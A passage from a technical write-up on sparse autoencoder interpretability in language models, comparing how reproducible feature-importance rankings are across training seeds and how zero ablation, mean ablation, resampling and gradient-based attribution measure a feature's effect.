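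In these models, PC1 and the need to preserve it are properties of the language model. The SAE's training run largely determines how the SAE divides PC1 among its features, and so which single removals do the most damage.

### Penalizing large activations

The explanation also predicts that an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations should make the top features agree. In the two-feature example, the activations add up to 576, while a single feature along PC1 would need only 100, so the penalty should push the SAE away from steeply angled tiles.

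Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and trained with five seeds at each of four penalty strengths. In the table, "partly aligned" means a squared cosine with PC1 of at least 0.01 and below 0.3.

| Penalty strength | Top 50 with a match (%) | Partly aligned features per SAE | Partly aligned features with a match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 65 | 2.7 |
| 0.03 | 14.8 | 97 | 25.9 |
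| 0.1 | 52.1 | 461 | 63.3 |
| 0.3 | 94.9 | 1,307 | 71.7 |

The match rate rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The number of active features per token and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1 percent, so a better or sparser reconstruction can't explain the improvement.

With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features grew twentyfold, and they still made up 73 percent of the top 50, although the two-feature example suggests that a few well-aligned features would replace the tiles. But different seeds now learned similar partly aligned features. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part from matched top features and found that the penalty raised the average cosine between the remainders from 0.17 to 0.83. The penalty apparently removed most of the freedom in what those remainders could be, without concentrating PC1 in a few features.

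A similar penalty raised the match rate in Pythia-1.4B from 10 to 94 percent, although with only two seeds. But in another set of GPT-2 runs with somewhat different training settings, a penalty strength of 0.3 left only 53 live features in the median SAE, and they explained none of the variance outside PC1.

Other types of SAE show the same pattern. In the models where PC1 holds at least 93 percent of the variance, important features recur less often than ordinary ones when the SAE uses TopK, BatchTopK or a version of JumpReLU. When it uses a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, in all eight models tested, 95 to 100 percent of the top 50 features have a match.

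Initializing one feature along PC1 helps even without a penalty. In GPT-2, it raised the match rate for the top 50 from 5.5 to 68 percent, but the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 also rose, from 14.9 to 16.5 percent. The number of live features fell from 2,864 to 2,106, which may explain the poorer reconstruction.

### Setting PC1 aside

Delisle and Tan use a more thorough repair, which they call PC1 bypass. They subtract the PC1 part from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the PC1 part back before the later layers run. The model still receives its massive activations, but the SAE's features don't have to reconstruct them.

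For an SAE that already exists, they leave the SAE alone and drop every feature with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1 from the ranking. Both repairs work about equally well:

| Model | Top 50 with a match, aligned features dropped (%) | Top 50 with a match, PC1 bypass (%) | Reduction in splice cost with bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95.0 | 99.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-2 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 8.3 |
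| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 94.5 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 90.0 | 92.0 | 10.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96.0 | 95.5 | 10.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 87.0 | 83.0 | 7.8 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.5 | 81.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.0 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 94.5 | 2.8 |

Bypass also improves the SAE, most of all in Qwen, where the error outside PC1 falls by 34 percent. Part of this gain could come from bypass storing an extra number for each token, the size of the PC1 part. When Delisle and Tan lowered the limit to 63 active features to compensate, Qwen kept 99 percent of its improvement, while GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept 68 to 80 percent.

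Two controls suggest that PC1 is the direction responsible for the low match rates. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 from the activations raised the match rate for the top 50 features from 4 to 86 percent, and removing the first 2 to 50 components raised it to between 74 and 90 percent. In crosscoders, which rebuild two sets of activations at once, bypassing PC1 raised the match rate from 3 or 4 percent to between 83 and 93 percent, while bypassing a random direction left it at about 1 to 3 percent. The crosscoder features were ranked by their contribution to the reconstruction, not to the loss.

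Neither repair removes ordinary seed dependence. With bypass, only 44 to 68 percent of all live features have a match, about the same as before. Removing the aligned features can still damage the model even after they are dropped from the ranking, so the original ranking is still the right one for predicting which edits to a particular SAE will do damage. The filtered ranking is better for finding features that another SAE would also find.

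### Where important features do recur

The problem does not occur in the Gemma models, where the top features recur more often than average without any repair. It also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, 8 percent of the top 50 features have a match at layer 12, compared with 96 percent at the final layer, where PC1 no longer dominates.

A dominant PC1 doesn't always make the whole ranking unreliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 explains as much of the variance as in GPT-2, but 39.5 percent of the top features recur. Its 62 tiles fire almost only on the special token at the start of each text, and they account for a smaller share of the total importance than in GPT-2.

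Delisle and Tan trained their small SAEs on 5 million tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for Pythia-160M and found that longer training increases agreement. More training might therefore reduce some of the disagreement. Making the SAE larger may not help, since doubling the number of features in the GPT-2 SAE left the median number of tiles almost unchanged, at 64.

Many public SAEs may escape the problem because their developers rescale activations or leave out the most extreme ones. In OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, rescaling brings the proportional error outside PC1 to within about 3 percent of the total proportional error, whereas the two differ by a factor of about 890 in Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs. But these figures measure only reconstruction, so they don't show whether the features with the largest ablation effects would recur if someone retrained those SAEs from another seed.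 The finding about important features also comes from a single recent preprint and still needs independent replication.

### Most of the useful signal is stable

A larger experiment on GPT-2 seems at first to give the opposite answer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, and called the feature stable if at least 95 percent did and unstable if at most 5 percent did. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs.

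They then removed random groups of features and measured the loss. Unstable features fire on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the stable features still harmed both the predictions and the reconstruction much more.

This finding is about typical features, while the reversal Delisle and Tan found is at the very top of a ranking, so both can be true. Tiles make up about 2 percent of the live features in their GPT-2 SAEs, and the features ranked just below them recur more often than average. After bypass, the ten most important features recur at 1.4 to 2 times the average rate in every model.

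Some tension remains, because a large random group of unstable features should include a few tiles. Their damage might not stand out, because in GPT-2 it probably falls mostly on predictions at the first position, so longer passages would dilute it, and because tiles removed together do less harm off PC1. Ranking the features of the 96 SAEs by the effect of removing each one alone would show whether any unstable features have very large effects.

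Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features aren't just noise. The directions of one SAE's unstable features span nearly the same lower-dimensional region as those of another. Two SAEs can cover the same region with different sets of axes, as two maps of a town can use differently rotated grids. A simple classifier trained to recognize one SAE's unstable features from their decoder directions worked almost as well on another SAE.

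Delisle and Tan found a similar partial agreement between seeds for their PC1-aligned groups. The individual features differ, but the regions they span overlap. In Qwen, the overlap scored 0.36, where 1 means that one region lies entirely within the other and chance would give 0.04.

### Does a matched feature have the same effect?

These match rates all compare directions. Two features can point the same way but fire on different tokens, so removing them could have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this directly in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors.

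Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li then paired each feature with one partner in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the feature, separately removed its partner, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output on images not used for training. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

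| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Active features per token | Pairs that passed (%) | Pairs with similar directions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12 | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41 | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70 | 1,790 of 2,016 |

The last column covers pairs with similar directions, meaning that their encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7. No other pairs passed in these settings, but similar directions did not guarantee a pass, since 208 of the 512 similar pairs at DINOv2 layer 6 failed. When Li gave each feature another feature's partner, none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed.

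A formula from the same paper explains why a match in direction can fall short. Let c be the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and r the overall size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. At the layer where the edit takes place, the relative squared difference is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

The best possible value of r is cρ, which gives a difference of 1 − (cρ)². To keep the difference at or below 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 counts as a match under the usual rule, but even if both features fire in perfect proportion, the difference is at least 0.51. Later layers could change this figure, but the comparison at the edited layer predicted the final result correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The high match rates after Delisle and Tan's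 repairs therefore show that the directions recur, but don't guarantee that removing the matched features would have the same effect.

Li's percentages may not carry over to language models. The SAEs used an L1 penalty instead of TopK, and Li sampled features at random instead of taking the most important ones. The setting with the lowest pass rate also had by far the most active features per token, which may partly explain its low rate.

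Li also tried to reproduce each removal with several features from the other SAE, in case one feature had split into many. In the most successful setting, a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. Among pairs with dissimilar directions, it made at most 11 failing pairs pass in any setting. Even if two SAEs cover the same region with different axes, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose for language models, a fixed combination of features from one may not reproduce the removal of a feature from the other.

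## How much does the ranking depend on the way importance is measured?

The importance rankings so far came mostly from zero ablation. Researchers can also replace a feature's activation with a value other than zero, estimate the effect from gradients, or score the feature by when it fires, without intervening. In the table below, z is the activation of one feature, L(r) is the mean loss when r replaces z, and the gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes as z grows. The table gives the compute each method needs for an SAE with n features.

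| Measure | Formula | Runs of the model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | L(0) − L(z) | n | Loss if the feature never fires |
| Mean ablation | L(average z) − L(z) | n | Loss if the activation stops varying |
| Resampling at every token | L(random z) − L(z), averaged over draws | n per draw | Loss if the activation no longer depends on the token |
| Resampling at active tokens | The same, but only where z > 0 | n per draw | Loss if the feature fires on the right tokens at the wrong strength |
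| Gradient × activation | Sum of \|z g\| over tokens | 1, forward and backward | Sensitivity to a small change in strength |
| Integrated gradients | As above, with g averaged along a path from zero | Often 16 to 128, forward and backward | Share of the total effect of all features |
| Activation scores | For example, the correlation of z with the output | 1, forward only | Which features accompany a behavior |

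The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Zero-ablating each of the 2,962 live features in one GPT-2 SAE, on about 33,000 tokens, means running 97 million tokens through the later layers. Resampling with 16 random draws per feature, the number Delisle and Tan used, raises that to 1.6 billion. A gradient method needs far less computation because it scores every feature at once.

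### One feature, two replacements

Suppose a feature fires on two of ten tokens, with activations of 4 and 6. Its average over all ten tokens is 1. Zero ablation subtracts 4 and 6 at the two active tokens and leaves the other eight unchanged. Mean ablation subtracts 3 and 5 at the active tokens, but it also adds 1 at each of the other eight.

Two hypothetical features, A and B, both have these activations. For A, removing one unit of activation at a token where the feature is active raises the loss by 0.10 nats, and adding one unit at a token where it is inactive raises the loss by 0.05 nats. For B, the increases are 0.11 nats and zero.

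| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, total at active tokens | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Mean ablation, total at active tokens | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Mean ablation, total at silent tokens | 0.40 | 0 |
| Effect of zero ablation per token | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Effect of mean ablation per token | 0.120 | 0.088 |

B ranks above A under zero ablation but below it under mean ablation. The extra damage from A comes entirely from tokens where A did not fire, so it is a poor measure of what the model loses without A.

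Mean ablation always adds as much in total as it removes (here, 8 units each way). If the loss responds linearly, as in this example, the effect of mean ablation is therefore minus the covariance of z and g. The effect of zero ablation is the same quantity minus the product of the averages of z and g. For feature A, this is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, the value in the table.

Guo and colleagues estimated both terms for features they had selected on eleven tasks, measuring the effect on the log-probability of the right answer. The covariance term was larger in 52 percent of the estimates for GPT-2, 34 and 39 percent for the two Gemma-2 models, and 17 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the rest, most of the first-order effect of zero ablation came from the term that replacement with the exact average would remove. Setting a feature to zero and replacing it with its average can therefore have quite different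 effects on narrow task prompts.

### Losing information and inserting it

Zero has no special meaning for many parts of a model, which is why *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls replacing an output with zero arbitrary. An attention head, for instance, may never output zero in normal use. Mean ablation and resampling keep the model closer to its usual states, but they delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts and leave whatever the component contributes equally to all of them.

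*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes the same information, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the difference must come from spoofing.

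They tested this on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2, using the name task described earlier. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33 percent as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the measured effect of zero ablation was therefore spoofing.

They also compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable reference because it changes little besides the names. However, it isn't a ground truth, and few kinds of text allow such substitutions.

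The objection to setting activations to zero is weaker for SAE features. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so zero is its most common value and a natural way to represent its absence. But zeroing a feature can still produce an abnormal combination of activations. If two features always fire together, removing only one gives the later layers an input as unusual as a zero output from an attention head.

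### A head that matters only under zero ablation

An informal experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B shows how far the two methods can diverge. The author trained an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12 and found one that fires on the second occurrence of a repeated word. The author then removed the layer's attention heads one at a time to find which one drives the feature, using 2,000 synthetic sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B.

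Setting the output of head 3 to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent. Replacing the output with its average over the same sequences raised the activation by 7 percent. After this comparison, the author abandoned a half-drafted account of a circuit in which head 3 drives the feature. The two methods don't always disagree, even within this layer, since removing head 6 reduced another feature's activation by about 30 percent under both.

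The author trusts the mean-ablation result more, because heads don't normally output zero. But every test sequence contained a repetition. If head 3 sends much the same signal whenever a word repeats, the average over these sequences may preserve part of that signal, and mean ablation would then miss a real contribution. Averaging over ordinary text would help settle this. The result comes from one model and one layer, and it concerns a head's effect on a feature, so it doesn't show how often the loss ranking of SAE features would change.

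### How replacement changes the top 50

Delisle and Tan repeated their seed comparison with several replacement values. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that have a match in an SAE trained from another seed. The last column is for a variant of resampling at active tokens that draws values from similar positions in other passages.

| Model | Zero (%) | Mean (%) | Resampled at every token (%) | Resampled at active tokens (%) | Same, from similar positions (%) |
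|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5 | 46.0 | 32.0 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 50.5 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
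| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

These figures describe agreement between seeds, but they also limit how similar two rankings of the same SAE can be. In GPT-2, 5.5 percent of the top 50 is about 3 matched features, and 83 percent is about 42. Whether a feature has a match doesn't depend on the ranking, so at least 39 of the top 50 features must change when resampling at active tokens replaces zero ablation. In Pythia-1.4B, at least 11 must change.

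Zero ablation could still explain the low match rates, even though they stay as low or fall further with mean ablation and with resampling at every token. For a feature that fires rarely, both alternatives are close to zero ablation at the tokens where it fires, because its average activation is tiny and nearly all random draws from its activations are exactly zero. Resampling at every token also occasionally inserts the feature at full strength where it doesn't belong, which could do a lot of damage if the feature's normal activation is in the hundreds.

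Resampling at active tokens tests a nonzero replacement more cleanly and sharply raises the match rate in GPT-2, but it never removes the feature. If a feature always fired with an activation of 300, resampling would replace 300 with 300 and measure no effect, even if the model depended on the feature completely. This method therefore ranks features higher when their exact strength matters.

This probably explains the jump in GPT-2. The tiles jointly reconstruct PC1, and removing one does damage because the others' contributions no longer cancel. Massive activations are nearly the same size in every text, so a tile's activation may also vary little, and replacing it with its value from another passage would leave most of the cancellation intact. The further rise in most models when the values come from similar positions fits this explanation, but Delisle and Tan did not test it directly.

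Resampling at active tokens therefore shows that much of the harm from removing a tile depends on switching the feature off. It doesn't show that zero ablation gives false results for the tiles, since removing one from that SAE does harm the predictions. In Pythia-1.4B, the match rate of 27.5 percent is still far below the 65 percent for all the features tested, so some seed dependence remains even when features stay on. Training the SAE with PC1 bypass raises the match rate to 95.5 percent.

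The comparison is complete only for GPT-2 and the two smallest Pythia models. For the other six models, the resampling experiments covered only some features, most of them chosen because they ranked high under other measures or aligned with PC1. In Qwen, they covered 644 of 5,098 live features. The experiments could therefore have missed a feature that ranks high only under resampling.

### Estimates from gradients

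Using the gradient to estimate the effect of removal takes little compute. If a feature has activation z and the loss changes at rate g as z grows, setting z to zero changes the loss by about −z g. Attribution patching uses gradients in this way to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation.

Delisle and Tan rank features by the sum of |z g| over tokens, which counts every contribution as positive. This affects the ranking as well as the amount of compute needed. A feature that lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on half of its tokens and raises it by 0.1 nats on the other half has no effect on the mean loss, but it gets a high score under this measure.

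Integrated gradients reduce the dependence on a single gradient. The method scales all the feature activations together from zero to their actual values, measures the gradient at points along the way, and multiplies each feature's average gradient by its activation. The signed contributions of all features add up to the change in loss between zero and the actual activations. In the earlier example where either of two features was enough, removing one had no effect and removing both raised the loss by 2.15 nats. If the two features play identical roles, integrated gradients assign half of the 2.15 nats to each. The method can therefore detect redundant features that zero ablation misses, but its score no longer predicts the effect of removing one feature.

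The choice matters most in models where zero ablation seemed reliable:

| Model | Top 50 with a match, zero ablation (%) | Gradient × activation (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 45.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 |

In Gemma-2-9B, at least 38 of the top 50 features must differ between the zero ablation and gradient × activation rankings. The earlier finding that the Gemma models' most important features recur across seeds therefore holds for ablation but not for gradient scores, possibly because tiles have large activations, which can give them a high |z g| even if removing them does little harm. PC1 can't be the whole explanation, because bypass raises the gradient × activation figure for Gemma-2-9B only to 46.5 percent.

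The integrated-gradient figures for Qwen and Gemma-2-9B are less certain than the rest. Delisle and Tan added points along the path until the contributions summed to the right total and the top 50 stabilized, but some runs for these two models did not meet both conditions with 128 points.

### Why a large edit can defeat a gradient

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in an activation, but ablation may change the activation a lot. Suppose the right token's logit is 6 above that of the only other candidate. The loss is then 0.0025 nats, and its gradient is close to zero. The next table compares the true rise in loss with the gradient estimate for removing a feature that contributed 0.5, 2 or all 6 of this advantage.

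| Logit advantage removed | True rise in loss | Gradient estimate | Estimate with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0157 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 |
| 6 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 0.059 |

The gradient estimate is about a quarter too low for the smallest edit and too low by a factor of 47 for the largest. The last column adds a correction for curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The correction improves the estimates for the two smaller edits, but the estimate for the largest is still far off.

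Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyze this error in general. If an edit δ changes an activation, the gradient estimate is g·δ, and the true change differs from it by

½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where the matrix H contains the curvature. If the curvature changes smoothly along the edit, the remainder grows at most with the cube of the edit's length. An edit twice as long can then have four times the curvature error and eight times the remainder.

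Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the edit. In three model families, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature at the edited neuron alone. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates based on the neuron alone made them worse.

They propose dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the estimate is reliable, while a ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example above, the ratios are 0.25, 1.0 and 3.0. Computing the curvature term takes one extra backward pass. Splitting a large edit into smaller steps reduces the error further. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced it by up to 82 percent. These tests did not include SAE features.

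Gradient estimates are particularly poor for massive activations. In the earlier normalization example, deleting the massive component increases the remainder that the next layer receives from 1.07 to 64, but the gradient predicts an increase to only 2.13. A gradient ranking could therefore rank a feature too low when removing it would break the model, because slightly reducing its activation has almost no effect.

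### Why activation statistics cannot settle the effect

The scores that take the least compute use no intervention or gradient. A researcher records when each feature fires and looks for features whose activations correlate with some output, such as a high probability for the right answer. Guo and colleagues prove that such data generally cannot determine what an intervention will do.

Natural text shows how the model responds only to activations that occur. Suppose an activation has two numbers and a researcher observes (0, 2) with output 1 and (4, 2) with output 3. The second number never changes. The data fit a model whose output is 1 + x₁/2, but they fit equally well if the output is

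1 + x₁/2 + t (x₂ − 2)

for any t. If a feature supplies the second number, removing it changes x₂ from 2 to 0 and the output by −2t. That could be a large rise, a large fall or nothing, and no statistic computed from the two observations can tell which.

The general proof has the same form. Let F(x) be the model's output for activation x, and let V contain every direction that can be built from differences between activations that occur. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to V and one observed activation x₁, and define

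F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so F and F_ζ produce the same data. But for an intervention with average edit u, the effect under F_ζ differs from the effect under F by u·ζ. If any part of u lies outside V, ζ can be chosen to give the effect any value. Correlations, rank tests and regression coefficients depend only on the observed data, so they can't determine the effect in this case.

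The result applies only if F_ζ counts as a possible model and the edit has a component outside V. With enough varied text, V might include every direction. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so V had at most ten dimensions and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside it. Anyone with access to the model's weights can still determine the effect by computing the gradient or carrying out the intervention.

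Even if we observed every direction, a feature could correlate with the output only because it nearly always fires with another feature that the model uses. Removing the first feature would then have no effect.

### Gradients against activation scores in practice

On the "Turkish" prompt from the first section, removing the feature that ranked first in the statistical test barely changed the prediction, while removing the one ranked 23rd had a clear effect. The gradient predicted both results fairly well. On the standardized scale that Guo and colleagues use for log-probabilities, it predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature, and the actual change was 0.015. For the 23rd, it predicted 0.224, and the actual change was 0.201.

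They repeated the comparison on thousands of prompt-feature pairs. The alternative to the gradient was a linear probe, in this case a regression that predicts the answer's log-probability from the activation along the feature's direction at the last token. The first two columns of numbers show how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the effect of removing a feature, when that effect was nonzero. The last column shows the correlation between the gradient prediction and the actual effect within a task.

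| Model | Gradient, right sign (%) | Probe, right sign (%) | Gradient, correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 | 0.97 |

The probe does worse than chance because it often predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. This happens whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, the only one the probe reads. Probes that average over all prompt positions largely avoid this problem, but they still gave the wrong sign for the average first-order effect in 16 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of average, and usually overstated its size. The activation scores are poor predictors, but the gap between 91 and 22 percent exaggerates how often a probe predicts the wrong direction.

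The correlations of about 0.6 in the Gemma models also show that a gradient can predict the sign of an effect reliably but its size much less reliably, and a ranking depends on size. Guo and colleagues therefore tested selection directly by choosing up to ten features per task on some prompts and removing them together on others. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or regression coefficients. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the statistical test from the "Turkish" example in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out chance.

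The gradient also became less accurate as the edits grew. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction at the strength of its largest observed activation, the gradient was off by more than half its own value for 4 to 24 percent of the features picked by the statistical test. At five times that strength, the share rose to 65 to 74 percent. None of these experiments edited the first token, where many models have their massive activations, so the good results for gradients don't cover the removals most likely to break a model.

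## What does a large or small effect show about the model's computation?

An ablation effect measures how much one edit changes the model's loss on one body of text. Researchers need more evidence than this to conclude that a feature with a large effect is a unit of the model's computation, or that the model doesn't use a feature with a small effect, though either conclusion can be right.

### Necessity, sufficiency and use

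A feature is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails when the feature is missing and everything else stays the same. It is sufficient if adding it produces the behavior. The model uses the feature if its later layers respond to the values that the feature takes on ordinary text. These properties can come apart:

| How the later layers respond | Necessary | Sufficient | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
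| They need either of two features | No | Yes | Yes |
| They need both features | Yes | No | Yes |
| They ignore the feature, which always fires with one they need | No | No | No |
| They ignore the feature at its usual strength but respond at ten times that | No | Only at abnormal strength | No |

Removing a single feature tests necessity, so it would miss the use in the first row. Steering, which means adding a feature or raising its activation to change the output, tests sufficiency and could wrongly suggest use in the last row. A feature that passes both tests at normal strengths is a much better candidate for a unit of computation than one that passes only one.

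### One French feature

A feature can be necessary for one behavior and not for a closely related one. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 also suppressed the model's French writing, but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The paper concludes that understanding French and tending to write it depend on separate mechanisms, and that such edits change the model's output but not its knowledge.

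The result is good evidence that the feature matters for writing French and isn't necessary for understanding it. It is weaker evidence that the feature plays no part in understanding French, because other features may carry the same information, or earlier layers may already have processed the French text. Removing several French features together, at several layers, would help test this. MMLU is in English, so the intact score mainly shows that the edit did not damage the model in general.

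*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) provides evidence on sufficiency from two earlier Gemma models. Changing one SAE feature at one layer switched the output from English to one of four target languages, including French, with up to 90 percent success. The two studies used different models, so they don't show that any one feature is both necessary and sufficient. A feature that switches the output to French doesn't have to contain French grammar or vocabulary, because it may only select a language that the rest of the model can already write.

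The French feature would probably get a tiny score in a ranking by mean loss on English Wikipedia, because it would seldom fire there. Testing whether a feature matters for a behavior requires inputs that call for that behavior.

### When a large effect misleads

A large effect is most convincing when the damage matches the feature's label. For example, when Bricken and colleagues removed an Arabic-script feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic in particular. A rise in the mean loss alone doesn't show such a match, and it may come from an edit that puts the model in a state it never normally enters.

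Suppose the component of the residual stream along some direction u never exceeds 5 on ordinary text. It has no effect on the later layers up to 100, but each unit beyond that adds 0.02 nats to the loss. Removing one of the two canceling features in the earlier example left a component of 284 along u. The loss would then rise by 184 × 0.02, or about 3.7 nats, even though the later layers never use u on ordinary text.

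One reply is that every ablation produces a somewhat unusual activation, so accepting this objection would mean rejecting all ablation evidence. But some ablations produce more unusual activations than others, and researchers can test for this by checking whether the edited vector lies within the range of real activations. They can also add a random vector of the same length as the one removed, to see whether any edit that large would do similar damage. The objection is serious for the tiles that jointly reconstruct PC1, because removing one stops their contributions from cancelling.

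An edit can also damage computation that every prediction relies on. Delisle and Tan tested this for PC1 without an SAE. They replaced the PC1 part of the residual stream with either its overall average or its average at the same token position in other texts. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats.

| Model | PC1 set to its overall average | PC1 set to its average for the position |
|---|---|---|
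| GPT-2 | 0.799 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.010 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.330 | 0.002 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.223 | 0.079 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.545 | 0.143 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.865 | 1.859 |

In the first four models, substituting the position average does almost no harm, just as replacing the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B with averages did no harm. Much of the damage remains in Qwen and Pythia-6.9B, perhaps because their massive activations appear at different positions in different texts.

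PC1 also contains little information about a text's content. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognize sentiment, news topic and emotion from GPT-2's activations. Average accuracy over four tasks was 80.0 percent with the full activation, the same without PC1, and 38.2 percent with PC1 alone. Random guessing would score about 35 percent. Damage from losing PC1 would therefore be very weak evidence about any topic in a feature's label.

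Comparing the effect on different kinds of text can catch this mistake. If removing a feature labeled "French" raises the loss as much on English text as on French text, the label doesn't explain the increase.

### When a small effect misleads

Removing a feature may have a small mean effect because the model doesn't use it, but also because the feature rarely fires, other features carry the same information, or later layers compensate for the removal. The evidence that the model doesn't use a feature is strongest when the feature fires often in the test text, removing it changes nothing even where it fires, and removing it together with related features changes nothing either.

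Setting a feature to zero may also be too weak an intervention to reveal its influence. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), setting biology features to zero was ineffective at removing the model's biology knowledge, but pushing their activations below zero worked. This shows that the features' directions can influence the model's answers. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on those features, because a negative activation adds a signal pointing the opposite way, which an SAE feature never does on its own.

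It is almost impossible to establish that a model doesn't use a feature, because someone could always argue that the feature matters on untested inputs or that hidden backups compensate for its removal. Researchers can instead make a narrower claim that others can check, such as "On these 10,000 French sentences, removing the feature raises the loss by less than 0.001 nats per firing."

### Does importance predict successful steering?

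If large ablation effects identify the features a model computes with, editing those features should also be a good way to change its behavior. Delisle and Tan tested this on subject–verb agreement. They took two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied the activations of up to five features from the second sentence into the first. An edit counted as a success if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", but left the preference unchanged when the copied activations came from a sentence in which only a noun other than the subject had changed.

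They chose the features from four pools of 50, adding whichever feature moved the logits most toward the new verb. The table gives average success rates over three seeds. In the last column, the edit is twice as large as the real difference between the sentences.

| Model | Most important 50 (%) | Most important 50, PC1-aligned features excluded (%) | PC1 bypass (%) | Random active features (%) | PC1-aligned features excluded, edit doubled (%) |
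|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 72.9 |
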